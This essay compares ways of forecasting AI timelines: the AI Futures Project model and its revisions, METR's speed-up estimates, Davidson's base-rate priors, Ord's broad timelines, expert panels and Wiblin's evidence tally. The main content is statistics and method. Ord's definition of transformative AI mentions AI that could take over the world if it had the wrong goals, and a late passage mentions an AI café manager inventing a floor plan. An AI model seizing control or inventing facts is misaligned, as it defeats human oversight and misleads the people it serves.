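In August Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, and he thought an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up in April, and their surveys suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, after a correction for Mythos scoring above the long-term trend on Anthropic's capabilities index. Those figures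 would give early 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the uplift, 1.04, comes from a METR study. METR thought the results were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. With that lower bound and his five-month doubling time, the date would be spring 2030.

The full model replaces the straight extrapolation with an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. It sets the curve's ceiling above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that people always did some tasks better. The forecaster supplies today's uplift and its growth, and the model calculates the level of capability at which AI no longer needs human programmers.

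Revenue is the third anchor. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the model treats as another scale for effective compute. The forecaster guesses what the company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Lifland and colleagues expected revenue growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as their central range. Anthropic's third-quarter growth was already slightly below that range, at the equivalent of about 4.6-fold a year.

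Research feedback then affects the date. As AI takes over more coding, researchers can run experiments sooner and find better algorithms faster. This raises effective compute, which makes the next AI systems better at coding and at what Lifland and colleagues call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments that teach researchers the most. The model also includes growth in computing power and the human workforce, either of which may slow. Since August, the model has assumed that companies must train a new system before they benefit from a better algorithm, which makes very sudden jumps in capability less likely.

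Each forecaster chooses the inputs, gives each anchor a weight and then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain mistakes and because companies might run short of useful training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, and it seems to have helped. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident, and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo barely changed his result. In August they gave these dates for an automated coder:

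| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters use the same equations, yet the middle 80% of Lifland's forecast covers 43 years and Kokotajlo's covers three. They have to state their assumptions to use the model, but they still choose those assumptions themselves.

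Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave almost the same date, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he seems to give it, because he chose all the inputs himself and used the same forecast of effective compute to turn each anchor into a date. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that fitted their existing views. If each anchor is typically a year out and the errors are independent, averaging the three dates reduces the typical error to about seven months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is still about eleven months.

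### New data or a new model?

A forecast can shift because the world has changed or because the forecaster has changed her method, and readers often can't tell which. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts for both reasons.

In December 2025 the project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with one that put full automation of coding about three years later. The project attributed this shift less to new data than to changes in the model, chiefly a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Some news articles treated the shift as a change in the forecasters' own views. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their personal medians had moved gradually. To reduce the confusion, they also changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default instead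 of Lifland's.

The spring revision moved the forecasts in the other direction. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. This was weeks after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. But the project's reasons included changed parameters as well as new data, so not all of the shift of more than a year reflects what the forecasters learned from new evidence in those three months.

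By August, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier by about another half a year. The new data included the staff surveys and a preliminary test in which Claude Opus 5 chose research directions about as well as human experts. Lifland and colleagues also judged that the world was moving at about 75% of *AI 2027*'s pace, and Kokotajlo brought his date forward by a month in response. The model now included the uplift and revenue anchors. It also accounted for the need to train new systems, which slowed progress in the model after an automated coder arrived.

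The question also changed in August. Lifland and colleagues had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and team members had made different assumptions. From August, every date assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically possible, so a member who had previously allowed for a slowdown would give an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

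Forecasters could separate these effects by running the old model on the new data before changing anything else. The difference from the old forecast would be the effect of the data, and any further change would come from the new model or the new question.

### A result the model gave less than 4%

November's revision came mostly from new data. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report from inside Anthropic as implying that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a factor of at least 1.5.

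When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and the result happens, the forecaster may have been unlucky or the model may be wrong. Suppose she had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given the result a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 7.5, so she should now think the model is about 65% likely to be badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

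They therefore tried several methods for forecasting a superhuman AI researcher, AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
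| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method applies Bayes' rule by discarding every combination of inputs that didn't predict the observation. But if the model's structure is wrong, the few simulations that remain may match the observation for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that also matched a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. They seem not to have fully trusted the February date, since their own forecast was for some time in 2027.

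This agreement between methods has the same weakness as Kokotajlo's three anchors. Most of the methods depend on evidence from one company, so an error in METR's estimate or in Anthropic's records could affect several of them at once.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the next step, from faster AI research to earlier superintelligence. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but grew uncomfortable with how people were using them. In the AI Futures model, going from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is one more research problem, so faster research brings both closer. People with long timelines usually reject that link because they expect delays from outside AI research, such as the time it takes to collect data in other fields. METR's report has no evidence about such delays, so someone who expected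 them in October has no reason to expect them less now. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, although METR ruled out computing power for training as a major cause.

### Starting from a base rate

In Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021), Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they ignored nearly everything about how AI works. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers have been trying to build such programs since the field began at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the framework treats this effort as a series of trials, each of which could succeed. Nobody knows the chance of success, but each failure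 gives forecasters a reason to lower their estimate of it.

If each calendar year is one trial, the first had a chance of 1 in F, and n years have passed without success, then a simple version gives

chance of AGI within the next k years = k / (F + n + k − 1)

With F at 300 and 70 years of failure by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is 14/383, or 3.7%. A statistician with no information might start from even odds and set F at 2, which raises the chance to 16%. But that would have meant a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of the Dartmouth workshop, which looks absurd even without hindsight. Davidson chooses F by looking at other ambitious research goals, which is the "semi-informative" part of his method.

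Calendar years may also be the wrong measure of attempts, because the field has far more researchers and computing power than in 1970. One recent year might contain as many attempts as several early decades. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, therefore also counted researchers' working years and computing power used. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. For 2100, Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

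A method like this helps keep excitement about the latest models from swaying a forecaster, because she has to choose a starting probability before she considers them. But it leaves out almost everything people have learned about AI. With calendar years as trials, another year without AGI lowers the next year's chance from 1 in 370 to 1 in 371, and an AI passing a benchmark doesn't change the estimate. A critic in the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless, because he doesn't think it makes sense to speak of a first trial with a sensible probability.

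The base rate is more useful as a starting point for updating than as a forecast. To get from 3.7% to a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, a forecaster needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 26. Four independent indicators with a ratio of 2.5 each would exceed that, but three would fall short. A forecaster who already gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance can check whether her evidence is that strong after allowing for overlap between her indicators.

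### Ord's broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that nobody should have a narrow forecast while so many well-informed experts disagree. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that those who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, but when two equally capable people disagree, each should expect the other to see more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

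He adds that most experts' own forecasts are broad too. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of reaching it by then. He put the chance of its arrival at 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. His median wait at the time, four years, would have been a poor summary of that spread.

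Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Wiblin reports that the median was still 2038 in August, when Ord said he couldn't rule out its arrival in nine months.

Ord doesn't think broad uncertainty lets people choose whichever date suits them. If a mayor hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the fact that experts consider both outcomes possible doesn't justify planning as if it won't erupt.

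The main weakness of his approach is that disagreement among experts is only a rough guide to how uncertain a forecaster should be. Some disagreement comes from different definitions, and some experts may have better records or have seen evidence that others haven't. Treating them all as equals ignores those differences. A range of 3 to 100 years is also very hard to prove wrong.

A broad forecast should still respond to strong evidence. Ord gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. Evidence that is 2.5 times as likely if transformative AI arrives within five years as if it arrives later would raise that chance to 38% and bring his median forward to roughly 2034. A forecaster with broad timelines whose median never moves must think that all the news so far was about equally likely whether transformative AI arrives soon or later.

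### Asking many people

Panels are another way to avoid relying on one person's model. When people make different mistakes, many of them cancel out, and in the 2022 tournament the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. A panel can also include people with no stake in a particular theory of AI progress, and its organisers can keep asking the same questions for years.

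Averaging forecasts doesn't cancel errors that the forecasters share. If the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.5, a panel of 300 has an error only about 5% smaller than a panel of ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical forecasts for METR's 80% horizon in the spring, and both were far too low, so adding more people from either group wouldn't have helped.

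Panel members also respond to the same news. According to Forethought, thousands of AI researchers answered a survey about human-level AI in 2022 and again in 2023, and the wait they expected fell by about 30%. This may have been reasonable, since ChatGPT came out between the surveys, but it suggests a large panel can swing almost as much as one person. Panels are also slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2047 and 2050, for example, date from six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

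### Wiblin's tally

Many people who follow AI use no formula at all. They list what surprised them and move their forecast by feel. Wiblin did this openly in July, with seven numbered pieces of evidence from 2026. His final list has eight entries because he also counted the arrival of useful AI agents, which he had discussed beforehand:

| Evidence | Effect on his date | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Useful AI agents | Sooner | They came about a year earlier than he would have guessed |
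| AI companies' revenue | Sooner | Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it wasn't buying sales with losses |
| AI's help with Anthropic's research | Sooner | Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months |
| The jump at Claude Mythos | Sooner | It put AI three months ahead of schedule, and larger models may bring similar jumps in future |
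| The cost of longer thinking | Sooner | At 3% of the human cost, AI could think 30 times as long about an important problem before it cost as much as a person |
| METR's time horizon | None | It grew as he expected |
| An original result in mathematics | Unclear | OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing power it had spent trying to solve open problems |
| Messy real-world work | Later | In the AI Village, which gives AI agents public projects, they raised $2,000 for charity and drew 23 people to an event |

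He doesn't weight the entries, so the table doesn't show how he arrived at a date about one year earlier, and the five-to-one count of entries would be a poor substitute for weights. Readers can still use the list to make their own updates. Wiblin says the right update depends on what a person had expected, so someone who had predicted useful agents by the end of 2025 should ignore the first row.

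She might also discount the third row, because much of its evidence comes from Anthropic. For example, the company looked at past decisions its researchers considered mistakes and found that Mythos would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, Mythos did better only 20% of the time. AI systems also judged which direction was better.

An informal tally like this is quick, and it can include things that don't fit in a model, such as a café manager's invented floor plan. But it relies on memory. After a surprising year, people may misremember what they expected, and then they can't tell how much to update. Wiblin had published his views in January, so he could check what he had expected.

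Wiblin's list doesn't include how broad an AI's skills must be before it can improve itself without people, because he saw no good evidence on this in 2026. AI might need the insight of a star researcher, or a huge number of fast, competent AI researchers might be enough. Wiblin says he has no better idea than he had a year earlier. The AI Futures model requires an assumption about this, because one of its inputs is how much better a top researcher's taste is than a typical one's. In August Lifland raised his estimate from 3.7 times to 4.
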